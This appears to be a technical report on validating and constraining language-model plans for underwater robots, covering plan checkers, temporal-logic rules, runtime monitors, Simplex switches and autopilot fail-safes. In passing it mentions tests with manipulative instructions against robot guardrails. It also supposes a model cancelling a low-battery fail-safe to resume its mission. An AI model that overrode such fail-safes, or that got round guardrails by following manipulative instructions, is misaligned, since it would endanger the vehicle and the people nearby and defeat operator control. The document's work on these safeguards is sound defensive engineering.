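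After any repair, the software should run all six checks again, because fixing one step can break another. A repaired plan can also pass every check and still not match the instruction. For example, if the operator asked for a depth of 10 and the range check rejects the model's 100, the model might reply with set_depth(20). The new plan could pass, and the vehicle would photograph the foundation from twice the requested depth. To catch this, the software has to compare the plan with the operator's words, for instance by checking that the number 10 appears in both.

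### Readable text, real functions and sensible values

A schema, a formal description of the permitted output, can handle the first three checks together. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) use one for farm robots in *As You Wish*. Their schema lists each robot's actions and the parameters of those actions, and it requires every plan to have the structure of a behaviour tree. If a plan does not fit the schema, the software sends the error message back to the language model and prompts it to try again.

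Having the model write fewer values also helps. In Ellis and colleagues' system, the location of the structure comes from the database, and the model supplies only values that depend on the mission, such as how far to stay from the structure.

Generated code takes more work to check. A parser can turn a program into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of its structure in which each function call is a separate node. Checking software can then list every call without running the program. *A Modular LLM-Based Framework for Semantic Navigation and Perception in Mobile Robotics* (Gentile, 2025) applied this method to Python code that GPT-3.5 wrote for a simulated wheeled robot. If the parser found an undefined function, the software commented out that line and ran the rest.

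This prevents the program from crashing, but it could be more dangerous than a crash. If the undefined function were a misspelt confirm_clear, the vehicle would approach the foundation without asking about divers. Rejecting the whole program is safer for an underwater vehicle.

A syntax tree can also reveal a call that publishes thruster commands directly, but it often can't show what value a variable will have or whether a loop will end. *T3 Planner* (2025) therefore describes further tests of a generated motion controller, which check its logic and whether it does its intended job. The language model rewrites the code until the code passes every test. UROSA's slow position filter illustrated why someone other than the model should write such tests.

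### Validating the order of steps

A plan validator keeps a list of facts about the vehicle and its surroundings. It starts from the initial state s_0 and goes through the actions a_1 to a_n in order. For each one, it checks that the preconditions hold in the state before the action and then applies the effects:

s_i = T(s_(i−1), a_i)

The developer normally writes T, a table of what each action changes. The plan is valid if every precondition holds and the final state s_n meets the goal. In the flawed plan, "in position" is still false at the third step, so the validator rejects take_photo. *OceanChat*'s task planner uses the same kind of information to build a plan, whereas a validator uses it to check a plan the language model has already written.

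Ellis and colleagues collected 15 anode-testing plans, 12 of which had an unmet precondition. A validator with a correct table would have rejected all 12 every time.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model write the table too. GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated written plans, including the preconditions and effects, into input for a model checker, a program that searches a state machine for any path that breaks a stated property. For comparison, the same models also judged the plans directly.

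| Method | Correct verdicts | Invalid plans among those accepted | No usable translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model checker | 52% | 41% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 80% | 3% | None |
| GPT-5, model checker | 96% | 0.6% | 7% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 99.6% | 0.4% | None |

The first two columns leave out plans without a usable translation. If those count as errors, GPT-5 with the model checker was correct for about 89% of plans. It took about three times as long as direct judgement. Most of GPT-5's errors were rejections of valid plans, which is safer than accepting invalid ones. But Ramani and colleagues also found translations that passed the model checker without fully reflecting the plan, so a pass does not guarantee that the plan itself is valid.

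The text of these puzzles included every rule, so GPT-5's 99.6% may not carry over to a vehicle whose prompt is incomplete. A vehicle with a dozen functions needs only a short table, and a developer who writes it by hand doesn't need a translation step.

Some checkers that use formal notation still rely on a language model to judge the plan. In *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025), the model translates a household task into a formula, then examines each step of the plan alongside its neighbours and moves, removes or adds steps. One of the paper's formulas for making tea requires only that heating the water, adding the tea and serving all happen at some point, so a plan that served the tea first could still satisfy it. Any protection against the wrong order therefore comes from the model's judgement. Such a checker could be a useful source of suggestions, but the plans it edits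 should be validated like any others.

### Rules about order and time

Preconditions apply to individual actions, while rules for the whole mission are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL). G p means that p is always true, F p that p is true at some point, and X p that p is true at the next step. The formula p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, and that q does eventually become true. The weaker form p W q also allows q never to become true, as long as p then always stays true. The symbol ¬ means "not".

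| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never go below 30 metres | G ¬(depth > 30) |
| No approach until the operator has confirmed that no divers are in the water | ¬approach W clear |
| After a photograph, return to the launch point | G (photo → F home) |
| Start surfacing within 50 seconds of a low-battery warning | G (low_battery → F[0,50] surfacing) |

If the rule about divers used U instead of W, a mission would violate it if the operator called the mission off before giving the confirmation. The last rule has a time limit, without which the vehicle could surface an hour after the warning and still comply. Ordinary LTL describes the order of events but not the time between them, so this rule needs a timed notation such as Signal Temporal Logic, which was used earlier for the 1-metre clearance rule.

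To check a plan, software converts each formula into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the plan one step at a time. The automaton for the diver rule starts in a "waiting" state. A confirmation moves it to "cleared", and an approach while it is still waiting moves it to "violated". The flawed plan moves it to "violated" at move_forward. If a plan has branches, as a behaviour tree does, a model checker can test every branch.

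*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind for robots controlled by language models. It was developed at Brown University by a different group from the one behind *OceanChat*. GPT-4 translated English rules into LTL, and experts checked the formulas. The software then tested each action before the robot took it and blocked any that would break a rule. When an action was blocked, GPT-4 received an explanation and chose again.

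The safety chip was tested on simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. With the rules only in the prompt, GPT-4 obeyed them all in 56% of runs, and more precise English made little difference. With the safety chip and formulas that no expert had checked, it obeyed them all in 84% of runs when the rules were about visiting rooms and 94% when they also involved objects. With checked formulas, both rates were 100%. On a four-legged robot with more than five rules, GPT-4 never obeyed them all when they were only in its prompt, but always did with the safety chip.

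The 100% figure shows that the software enforced its formulas, but not that the robot was safe, because the method assumes that the software always has correct information about whether each fact is true. If the position estimate is off by 20 metres, the automaton will approve an approach to the foundation as a movement through open water. The gap between checked and unchecked formulas is the more useful result. An expert can quickly check a handful of site rules, and the same formulas then apply to every mission at the site.

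### Successors to the safety chip

Later systems try to produce the rules automatically. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, start from general rules, such as avoiding hazardous areas. A separate language model, which is not given the user's instruction, uses the robot's current map to turn these into specific rules. When the robot adds a person to the map, for example, the model can write a rule against going to that person's location. An automaton then checks the plan against the specific rules.

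In simulated tests with deliberately manipulative instructions, RoboGuard cut the share of instructions that led to unsafe plans from 92% to 2.3%, and the robot could still do all ten safe tasks. Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable rules. They also warn that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that linear temporal logic (LTL) may not suit situations where the robot's dynamics are critical. Both limits are serious for an underwater vehicle, because murky water makes accurate mapping harder and currents affect how the vehicle moves.

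*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that checks an instruction before any planning begins. A language model lists the hazards and any missing information, and fixed rules then determine whether the system accepts the instruction, rejects it or asks for clarification. An accepted instruction receives a "contract" with three kinds of condition. For the turbine, these might be to stay 1 metre away at all times, to take a photograph only when in position, and to stop if the battery runs low. Software steps through the plan and tests these conditions after each action. It tracks facts such as the robot's location but does not compute drift, so it would miss the fault in the 34-second move.

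In a 230-task test, SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe instructions and 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o with a safety prompt also accepted no unsafe instructions, but it accepted only 43 of the safe ones. RoboGuard accepted 39 of the unsafe ones. Obi and colleagues wrote SafeGate's initial hazard descriptions and supplied the benchmark, which may favour their system. The percentages imply that SafeGate asked for clarification on only about 13 of the 46 ambiguous instructions, where asking was the correct response, while GPT-4o asked on about 42. The test covered only the decision to accept an instruction, so it is not evidence about checking plans.

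*As You Wish* checks whether a plan matches the instruction. Two language models work separately from the same instruction. One writes the mission, and the other writes an LTL formula for what the mission should do. The SPIN model checker then tests the mission against the formula. In the turbine example, set_depth(20) would pass only if the second model made the same mistake about depth. Because the second model may also have misunderstood the instruction, a model from another company reviews sample sequences that satisfy the formula. Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that sharing even trivial information between the first two models introduced bias, so at first the software has them agree only on the number of tasks.

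The formulas use a restricted form of linear temporal logic that leaves out the "always" operator. They can express requirements such as "reach 10 metres, then photograph the north side", but not "always stay at least 1 metre away". The method tests whether a mission does what the operator asked, so a developer would still need separate safety rules.

Rules about distance and time can only be checked against a path, which a list of actions does not contain. *T3 Planner* applies Signal Temporal Logic to planned positions and times, and changes the timing if the margin for satisfying the rules falls below zero. *EvoPlan* (2026) applies such rules to measurements of a wheeled robot and its surroundings. For an underwater vehicle, software must first predict the path using a model of the vehicle and the water.

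### A world model that sets the durations

*World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot, 2026) gives the most direct underwater evidence for this kind of check. The language model chooses the movements, and a world model, which predicts the vehicle's motion, helps determine how long each should last. The tests used a BlueROV2 Heavy and a small surface vehicle called the Blueboat.

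Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, ran on a local computer. The software called it once per mission. For the underwater vehicle, the model chose from nine macro-actions: stabilise, forwards, backwards, left, right, up, down, turn left and turn right. The surface vehicle has only two thrusters and can't move sideways, so its list had five.

The world model predicts the next state from the present one:

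s_(t+1) = s_t + Δ_physics + Δ_learned

Here s_t is the vehicle's state, including its position, orientation and speed. Δ_physics is the change that Fossen's equations predict over one time step, and Δ_learned is a correction from a neural network. The equations enforce limits, such as the maximum thrust, so the network only has to learn the error in their predictions.

After a minute of simulated motion, the world model's typical error in the underwater vehicle's position was 6 millimetres when compared with the simulator that produced its training data. Compared with Gazebo, the error was 1.05 metres, more than the 1-metre clearance from the foundation. Buchholz and colleagues then trained the correction on 250,000 steps of Gazebo data, which took less than three minutes and reduced the error to 0.42 metres. The network's listed inputs do not include the current, so it may have learned the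 average conditions in those runs and may do worse in a different current.

An optimiser looks for the durations that minimise this cost:

J = d_goal + 0.1·L_path + 100·Σ_t φ(p_t)

The first term, d_goal, is the distance in metres between the vehicle's final position and the goal. L_path is the length of the path, also in metres. Its weight of 0.1 means that 10 metres of extra travel cost as much as finishing 1 metre further from the goal. The last term adds a penalty at every time step t, depending on the vehicle's predicted position p_t. The function φ treats each obstacle as a box with centre c and half-width h along each axis k:

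φ(p) = Σ_obstacles Π_k σ(10·(h_k − |p_k − c_k|))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For one obstacle, φ is close to 1 well inside the box, 0.5 at the middle of a face and close to 0 outside. A step inside the box therefore adds about 100 to the cost.

Suppose the world model makes ten predictions a second for the 34-second move. The predicted path keeps the vehicle inside the foundation for more than five seconds, which adds over 5,000 to the cost. A 24-second move has a total cost of about 2, so the optimiser will choose a move close to that one.

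The penalty fades quickly outside the box. Half a metre from a face, it adds only about 0.7 per time step, and at 1 metre about 0.005. The penalty therefore does little to enforce a 1-metre clearance. A developer can enlarge each box by the required clearance, the vehicle's size and an allowance for prediction error. For the surface vehicle, Buchholz and colleagues describe a similar enlargement that also allows for the current.

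The cost also leaves out battery use, the tether and the vehicle's final heading. A plan could bring the vehicle to the right point with its camera facing open water and still receive a low cost. To get the photograph, a developer would have to add a term for heading or have the autopilot control it.

The optimiser first multiplies all the durations by the same factor, trying ten factors between 0.5 and 5. It then lengthens or shortens individual steps, by 2 seconds at first and by as little as 0.05 seconds at the end. Finally, it adjusts all the durations together for 15 rounds, using the slope of the cost function to set the direction of each change.

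### When replanning makes things worse

The vehicle's real position gradually departs from the prediction, so the software can replan during the mission. After each movement, it reads the vehicle's measured state and optimises the durations of the remaining movements again, without calling the language model. Replanning sometimes fails when the vehicle has drifted into a state unlike those in the training data. The world model may then wrongly predict that the vehicle will reach the goal almost at once, so the optimiser shortens the remaining movements to almost nothing and the vehicle stops short of the goal.

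Buchholz and colleagues prevent this by having the software keep the old plan if the new plan's remaining time is less than half the old plan's. With 40 seconds left on the old plan, it would accept a new plan of 25 seconds but reject one of 15. On the slalom mission in Gazebo, which had the tightest route between obstacles, this rule raised the number of successes from one in ten trials to ten in ten, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Optimised plans that ran without replanning also reached every goal, so on this mission, replanning without the rule was worse than not replanning.

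The rule is crude because it would accept several 40% cuts in a row, and three of them would leave only about a fifth of the original time. It could also reject a correct plan if a strong current behind the vehicle had shortened the journey. The vehicle would then continue with the old durations and overshoot. Near a structure, it would be safer to hold position after a rejection and investigate the cause.

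### Results in Gazebo

Each vehicle had five missions, including a straight line, a slalom and a field of obstacles. Each planner attempted each mission ten times in Gazebo, with the ArduPilot autopilot in the loop. The table gives averages over the five missions.

| Vehicle and planner | Goals reached | Final distance from goal | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater, optimised with replanning | 100% | 0.58 m | 0 |
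| Underwater, optimised once | 100% | 0.62 m | 0 |
| Underwater, one factor for all durations | 0% | 3.17 m | Not reported |
| Underwater, unchecked | 0% | 8.53 m | About 18 |
| Surface, optimised with replanning | 20% | 1.54 m | 0 |
| Surface, optimised once | 20% | 1.63 m | 0 |
| Surface, one factor for all durations | 20% | 2.55 m | 0 |
| Surface, unchecked | 0% | 8.79 m | 4.6 |

For the underwater vehicle, the difference between checked and unchecked plans is very large. But the 50 runs were five missions repeated ten times each. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, they provide only as much evidence as about nine independent runs, which is enough to support claiming a success rate of only about 72%.

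The abstract states that both vehicles "reach every goal with zero predicted collisions". This result comes from the simpler simulator used to train the world model, where each planner attempted each mission three times. In Gazebo, the surface vehicle avoided obstacles but came within 1 metre of its goal in only 20% of trials. Buchholz and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail results vary too much over only ten trials, and that the average distances are more informative. But if the 20% covers all 50 trials, chance alone can't explain a rate that low. All three planners that used the world model scored 20%, which would fit success on one easy mission and failure on the other four.

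The surface vehicle had harder conditions in Gazebo. The simulation included waves, and the thrusters took 0.55 seconds to respond instead of the 0.15 seconds in the original model. The vehicle also can't correct a sideways error directly. An average miss of 1.5 metres may be acceptable in open water but would be too large for many inspections.

With one factor for all the durations, the underwater vehicle reached every goal in the simpler simulator but none in Gazebo. This was the clearest evidence that simulator results can be misleading, because a developer who had tested only in the simpler simulator would have had no reason to reject this approach. The optimised plans may have similar weaknesses that appear only in real water.

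It is less clear how much the language model contributed. The published algorithm compares the model's routes with routes generated by ordinary geometric code, then keeps the one that scores best. The paper does not report how often the algorithm chose the model's route, and there was no test with the geometric routes alone. It is also unclear where the durations in the unchecked plans came from. One passage states that the model attaches no numbers to its steps, but another refers to durations that it proposed. If the unchecked plans used arbitrary durations, their complete failure is not surprising.

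### Wrong routes and missing obstacles

The optimiser can change how long movements last, but it can't add movements or change their order. In 4 of 200 planning trials for the underwater vehicle, Gemma proposed heading directly towards an obstacle that required a sideways detour. In all four, the optimiser found durations that avoided a collision. Adjusting durations works only if the plan already contains movements that can take the vehicle round the obstacle.

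Suppose the vehicle starts 20 metres south of the foundation, which is 8 metres across, and the goal is 3 metres beyond the north face. If the plan contains only "forwards", no duration can get the vehicle to the goal without passing through the foundation. The best the optimiser can do is choose a duration that stops the vehicle just short of the south face, more than 11 metres from the goal. If the plan were "left, forwards, right", the optimiser could find a duration for each movement that takes the vehicle round the foundation.

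A wrong route therefore often leaves a large final distance even after optimisation. The developer can set a limit, such as 1 metre, and reject any plan that exceeds it. The software could then prompt the language model for a new route, specifying which obstacle was in the way. Buchholz and colleagues call the model only once, so their study does not show whether Gemma would correct its route.

The check also depends on knowing where the obstacles are. The underwater missions used positions from a survey made before the dive. If the survey places the foundation 2 metres too far south, the software may approve a path that hits the north face. The software also can't predict a collision with a fishing net that arrived after the survey.

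For the surface vehicle, Gemma also classified squares of a map as navigable or not. It was right for 96% of 180 test squares and wrong for about seven. In a test on two missions, the resulting obstacle boxes were within 75 centimetres of the true ones, but the maps were images of the simulated scenes. This method would not find an underwater cable or beam, because a view from above usually doesn't show one.

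Buchholz and colleagues did not test either vehicle in real water. Before relying on such a check, a developer could record the real vehicle's movements in a tank and compare them with the world model's predictions. The developer should then enlarge the obstacle boxes by at least the largest prediction error, since a margin equal to the average error would leave too little clearance on the worst runs.

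## Limiting the vehicle while it moves

A plan can pass every check before the dive and still end in a collision, because the checks rely on measurements that go out of date. In the earlier example, the vehicle started 20 metres from the foundation, and a 24-second move brought it to within 3 metres in a current of 0.2 metres per second. If the current strengthens to 0.3 metres per second after launch, the same move takes the vehicle 2.4 metres further and leaves a gap of 0.6 metres. A drifting position estimate can also bring the vehicle too close, even in still water. The vehicle therefore needs a runtime monitor, software that keeps measuring the clearance during the mission and can overrule the plan.

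### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, consists of two controllers and a switch. A complex controller runs the vehicle while it is well inside its limits. When the vehicle gets too close to a limit, the switch transfers control to a simple controller that engineers have tested thoroughly. For the turbine mission, the complex side would include the language model, the planner and the wrappers. The simple controller would only need to back the vehicle away from the foundation and hold position. The developer then has to show that the simple controller and the switch work, but not that the language model is always right.

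The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose the vehicle approaches at half a metre per second, its measured distance may be wrong by 0.5 metres, and the thrusters respond half a second after the measurement. With the 26 centimetres that the vehicle coasts, the switch must act at a measured distance of

1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.26 ≈ 2 metres

to keep the true distance above 1 metre. Reversing the thrusters would stop the vehicle within a few centimetres in still water, so the last term leaves something in reserve.

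The switch should be a short program that compares a few measurements with limits set in advance. Using a second language model would bring back the original problem. The switch needs at least one measurement that does not depend on the planner's position estimate, such as the range from a forward sonar. If the planner and the switch use the same drifting estimate, both will calculate the wrong location for the foundation.

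Every command has to pass through the switch, since a generated program that publishes thruster commands directly would bypass it. If the switch program crashes or its sonar stops reporting, the simple controller should take over by default. Control should return to the complex controller only once the vehicle has moved some distance back from the boundary and the operator has agreed. Otherwise the two controllers may keep alternating. The language model also needs a message that its last step was interrupted, or it will plan from a position the vehicle never reached.

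Even under the simple controller, a BlueROV2 Heavy cannot hold its place in a current faster than about 0.73 metres per second, however early the switch acts. The monitor should therefore end the approach when the measured current nears that speed, while the vehicle still has spare thrust.

### Capping the speed of approach

Switching controllers interrupts the mission, so it is better to slow the vehicle before a switch becomes necessary. A control barrier function does this by capping the approach speed according to the remaining clearance. For a vehicle at distance d from the structure and a minimum distance d_min, the cap on the closing speed v is

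v ≤ γ·(d − d_min)

The gain γ sets how steeply the speed cap falls as the distance shrinks. With a minimum distance of 1 metre and a gain of 0.5 per second, the cap is 1.0 metre per second at 3 metres, 0.2 at 1.4 metres and zero at 1 metre. At 0.8 metres the cap is negative, so the vehicle has to back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster.

The cap begins to slow a vehicle approaching at half a metre per second when the distance is 2 metres. A vehicle that always moves at the cap closes half of the remaining gap to the minimum distance every 1.4 seconds and never quite reaches it. In general, the developer chooses a function h that is positive when the vehicle is safe, here h = d − d_min, and requires dh/dt ≥ −γ·h. Software then finds the permitted velocity closest to the one requested. This changes only the part of the velocity that points towards the structure, so a vehicle circling the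 foundation at a constant distance doesn't slow down.

This rule limits speed relative to the foundation, not the water. At 1.4 metres from the foundation, in a current of 0.3 metres per second towards it, the thrusters must push against the current to keep the closing speed down to 0.2 metres per second. The monitor therefore needs a DVL or a rapidly updated range to the foundation.

An error of 0.5 metres in the measured distance can remove half of the margin. If the vehicle measures 1.4 metres but is really at 0.9, it is already past the limit, and the rule still allows it to approach at 0.2 metres per second. It will slow to a stop at a measured distance of 1 metre, which is really 0.5 metres. The remedy is to subtract the largest expected error e from the measured distance. During a delay T between measurement and response, the vehicle also travels a further v·T. Allowing for both gives

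v ≤ γ·(d − d_min − e)/(1 + γ·T)

The table shows the cap in metres per second. The half-second delay covers the sensor, the thrusters and the time the vehicle takes to slow down.

| Measured distance | No allowance | Allowing for 0.5 m of error | Allowing also for 0.5 s of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 2 m | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 m | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 m | 0.2 | Back away | Back away |

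Because of the allowance, the vehicle now stops at a measured 1.5 metres, which may really be 2 metres. An inspection that needs a gap of 1.2 metres is therefore no longer possible without a better sensor.

A short delay has little effect because the cap starts to slow the vehicle early. As a rule of thumb, the gain multiplied by the delay should stay below about 0.37. With a gain of 0.5, that permits a delay of up to about 0.74 seconds. The acoustic positioning system described earlier has a delay of 1.2 seconds. With no allowance in the cap, a vehicle approaching at half a metre per second would overshoot to 0.88 metres from the foundation. If the position were also wrong by 0.5 metres, only 0.38 metres would remain. Lowering the gain to 0.3 prevents the overshoot but makes the approach slower.

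The cap and the Simplex switch work well together if the switching distance depends on the vehicle's speed. The 2 metres calculated earlier applies at 0.5 metres per second. At 0.2 metres per second the vehicle coasts less far, and the same calculation gives about 1.8 metres. The corrected cap has already slowed the vehicle to that speed at 2 metres, so a vehicle that stays within the cap doesn't trigger the switch. If the switch does act, either the cap has failed or the current has become too strong, and both are good reasons to end the approach.

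Neither method can protect against an obstacle that the sensors miss. Limits can also conflict, for example when a diver is behind the vehicle and the foundation is in front. The developer has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, and it should be the one that protects the diver.

### Approved steps with fixed abort branches

A speed cap keeps the vehicle away from the foundation, but the vehicle also needs rules for responding to a leak or a low battery. A behaviour tree can combine those rules with the mission steps. The software runs through the tree several times a second, and each part reports success, failure or "still running". A sequence moves to its next part only after the current one succeeds, while a fallback moves on only after the current one fails.

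For the turbine mission, the tree could be a sequence of four parts:

1. Is the battery above its reserve? If not, leave the structure and surface.
2. Is the position reliable? If not, stop the approach and hold depth.
3. Is the clearance at least 1 metre? If not, back away.
4. Run the approved steps: descend, approach, photograph.

The language model may write only the fourth part, and the operator approves it before it runs. Engineers write and test the first three, which stay the same for every mission at the site. If the battery falls below its reserve while the vehicle is taking the photograph, the vehicle stops taking it and starts the return on the next pass through the tree.

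Two mistakes can defeat this design without producing an error message. The first is using a sequence "with memory", which many software libraries offer and which skips parts that have already succeeded. The software then checks the battery once and never again. The second is letting an abort branch report success. After the vehicle surfaces, the sequence would move on to the next part and might send the vehicle back down to finish the photograph. The abort branch should instead report "still running" until the operator resets the mission.

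*Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Pisa project that plans to use behaviour trees for inspecting ship hulls. The system has three layers: a Llama-based language model that turns requests such as "inspect the port side of the hull" into structured tasks, a behaviour tree that runs the tasks, and two AUVs that carry them out. The operator steers one AUV with a joystick, while a learned controller keeps the other in formation with its sonar on a chosen point of the hull.

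The researchers had designed initial mission templates and unfinished behaviour trees, but they set up the mission phases for the lake trial by hand. They tested the language model only in simulation, with templates and controlled queries. The lake trial used one real AUV, while the second AUV, the acoustic link and the ship's hull were simulated. The simulation left out currents, communication noise and sensor noise.

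Caissutti and colleagues show the vehicles' paths and judge the results promising, but had not yet formally evaluated them. They planned to count near-collisions and measure how far the following vehicle strays from formation. During training, that vehicle lost points for getting close to the hull. This penalty makes collisions less likely but does not enforce a minimum distance, so the vehicle would still need a cap like the one above. The project supports the layered design in principle, but the team did not test whether an abort branch would work.

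### What the autopilot does when something fails

The autopilot should have fail-safes that work even if the computer running the language model crashes. ArduSub, the version of ArduPilot for underwater vehicles, has several. The table combines ArduPilot's *Internal Leak Failsafe*, *Battery Failsafe*, *GCS Failsafe*, *Pilot Control Failsafe* and *EKF Failsafe* with the *Complete Parameter List* for version 4.5.7.

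| Problem | What triggers the fail-safe | Responses the developer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Any of up to three detectors | None, warn, surface |
| Low battery | Voltage below a threshold for more than 10 seconds, or too little charge left | None, stop the thrusters, surface |
| Lost ground-station messages | No message for 5 seconds, by default | None, warn, stop the thrusters, hold depth, surface |
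| Lost pilot input | No input for a set time of up to 3 seconds | None, warn, stop the thrusters |
| Unreliable position | Two of the compass, position and velocity checks fail for 1 second | None, warn, stop the thrusters |
| Lost terrain data in an automatic mission | The data stop arriving | Stop the thrusters, hold position, surface |

ArduSub's default settings need checking because, by default, it does nothing when the position estimate becomes unreliable in a mode that depends on it. The strongest alternative setting stops the thrusters, which leaves the vehicle drifting. A developer could instead have the runtime monitor switch to depth hold, which needs only the depth sensor. The vehicle would still drift sideways with the current, but a pilot could take over.

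The position check compares sensors with one another, so it detects a sudden disagreement better than a slow, consistent error. A DVL that is wrong by one centimetre per second could probably pass the check for the whole mission.

The default battery threshold is 10.5 volts. The BlueROV2's standard battery has four lithium-ion cells in series, so this is about 2.6 volts per cell, lower than such cells should normally be discharged. A developer who keeps this default may get the warning too late for the vehicle to complete its ascent. ArduPilot also allows a second, lower threshold with its own response.

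The guided mode, in which another computer sends the autopilot its targets, matters most for a language-model system. According to ArduPilot's *Sub Modes*, a vehicle that has received a target speed keeps following it for 3 seconds after the last message, then holds its position. If the program sending the targets crashes when the vehicle is 2 metres from the foundation and approaching at half a metre per second, the vehicle travels another 1.5 metres and ends up half a metre away. If the last message was a target position, the vehicle continues to that position and stops there, even if the position is unsafe. The speed cap should therefore run in a separate program that keeps working when the planner fails.

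The fail-safe for lost messages can also fail to trigger. It monitors "heartbeats", short messages that the ground station repeats to show it is connected. ArduPilot notes that the fail-safe stays inactive if no ground station ever connects, as could happen with an untethered vehicle. An older ArduSub guide, *Safety Setup Page (Failsafes)*, explains that if the onboard computer has the same identification number as the ground station, its own heartbeats can prevent the fail-safe from triggering when the cable to the surface breaks. Heartbeats also show only that a program is running. The language model may have stopped answering, so the monitor needs a separate time limit for the model's replies.

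A language model might cancel a fail-safe. ArduPilot's *Failsafes* explains that the vehicle stays in its fail-safe mode until the pilot changes the mode, but the onboard computer can also send mode changes. If the model treated a low-battery ascent as an error and called set_mode(guided), the vehicle would resume its inspection with a nearly empty battery. The battery fail-safe wouldn't trigger again unless its second threshold had been set. The simplest protection is to leave mode changes off the model's list of functions.

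### When surfacing makes matters worse

Surfacing is a sensible response in open water because the crew can see and recover the vehicle. Under a ship's hull, the vehicle would rise into the steel and keep pushing against it, possibly near a propeller or a water intake. Under ice, it may have no opening to surface through, no radio contact and no satellite position. Under a wind turbine or a pier, it may hit a beam or wrap its tether around one.

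ArduSub's surfacing mode needs no depth or position sensor, so it still works after many failures. For the same reason, it cannot detect what is overhead. The pilot can steer the vehicle during the ascent only if the link still works.

A vehicle with clear water directly above it can still drift into an obstacle as it rises. In the earlier example, the vehicle takes 40 seconds to rise from 10 metres. If the thrusters control only the ascent, a current of 0.2 metres per second carries it 8 metres sideways in that time, so it can end up against a hull 8 metres downstream of where it started.

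The same applies to a vehicle that floats up on its own. In *Ascent to the surface in an emergency*, a discussion on the forum of Blue Robotics, which makes the BlueROV2, one participant recommends making an ROV slightly buoyant so that it rises after a power failure or a cut tether. This is good advice in open water, but the BlueROV2 described earlier rises at only about 3 metres a minute in the sea, so from a depth of 10 metres it would drift about 40 metres in the same current before surfacing.

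Near an overhead obstacle, the vehicle should first leave by a route known to be clear and then surface, so it needs enough battery for both. From under the middle of a hull 30 metres wide, getting out takes 30 seconds at half a metre per second, or longer against a current, before the ascent begins. The monitor could start the exit at ArduSub's first battery threshold, and the autopilot could surface the vehicle at the second. A leak is harder to plan for, because 30 seconds of flooding might destroy the electronics. Under ice, the vehicle has little choice but to head for the opening, but beside a foundation an immediate ascent may be less risky.

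### Faulty thrusters and low batteries in AquaChat++

*AquaChat++* combines a language model's planning with a controller that adjusts for failed thrusters. In the controller, Saad, Akram and Hussain give each of the BlueROV2's six thrusters a health value from 0 (failed) to 1 (fully working). The software multiplies each thruster's force limits by this value, then finds the set of forces that comes closest to producing the requested motion. If one vertical thruster fails, for example, the other has to push harder to hold depth.

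In Gazebo, a simulated vehicle followed a spiral path round a net with up to three thrusters disabled. Its average position error along each axis never exceeded 12 centimetres. Its heading error was about 9 degrees with two thrusters disabled, the same as with none, but rose to 58 degrees with three disabled. For the three-thruster test, the researchers disabled two of the four horizontal thrusters and one of the two vertical ones. The remaining three could not control four independent motions (forwards, sideways, vertical and turning), so the vehicle lost control of its heading.

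Relying on position alone is risky, because a monitor that checked only the distance to the foundation would have detected no problem while the camera pointed at open water. The mission should end at that point, but the vehicle may still be able to return to its dock. The test did not measure how quickly the system would detect a fault, because the thrusters were out for the whole run and the controller was given their condition.

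Saad and colleagues used GPT-4o to handle battery and thruster limits in the planning layer. They specified in its prompt that each cage inspection used about 25% of the battery and that a vehicle must dock before its charge fell below 10%. They compared three planners, with 20 runs for each request. The first called GPT-4o once. The second added a person, who saw a 3D picture of the plan and the error messages from validation software, then approved the plan or asked for changes. The third divided the work among several language-model agents, which usually needed two to four rounds.

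| Request | GPT-4o, one call | With a person | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect with only 50% battery in each vehicle | 0% valid, 3.9 s | 95% valid, 105 s | 90% valid, 18 s |
| Allow for a failed vertical thruster | 0% valid, 3.2 s | 85% valid, 101.5 s | 80% valid, 18.5 s |

Stating the limits in the prompt was not enough for a single call. A sample plan in the paper contains the same mistake. It sends a fully charged vehicle to inspect four cages and gives its final charge as 0%, despite the 10% rule. The estimate also omits travel between the cages, so the real vehicle would run out earlier. Validation software should therefore do the battery calculation, and during the mission the monitor should compare the measured charge with the charge needed to return.

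The person improved on the several agents by only one run in 20, which could easily be chance, and took more than five times as long. Both took far longer than a single call. This delay matters more during a dive than before one, because the vehicle may drift while it waits.

### Diagnosing a fault during the mission

Fixed abort branches work only for problems that someone foresaw. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026) tested whether a language model could handle unforeseen ones. Their arrangement is nearly the reverse of Simplex. Conventional software runs the AUV, and the language model takes part only after a detector finds unusual behaviour. The model then lists possible causes and writes a new mission file, which other software checks before the vehicle follows it.

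The simulated fault, based on real incidents with a long-range AUV, was a weight moving forward inside the hull. The vehicle could manage a shift of 5 millimetres, so continuing was correct. A shift of 5 centimetres was more than the elevator, the horizontal control fin, could counter, and the vehicle had to drop a weight and float up. There were 480 trials, and each percentage below is based on 30 of them.

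| Correct decisions | Small shift, level travel | Small shift, descent | Large shift, level travel | Large shift, descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |
| nemotron-nano-12b-v2 | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
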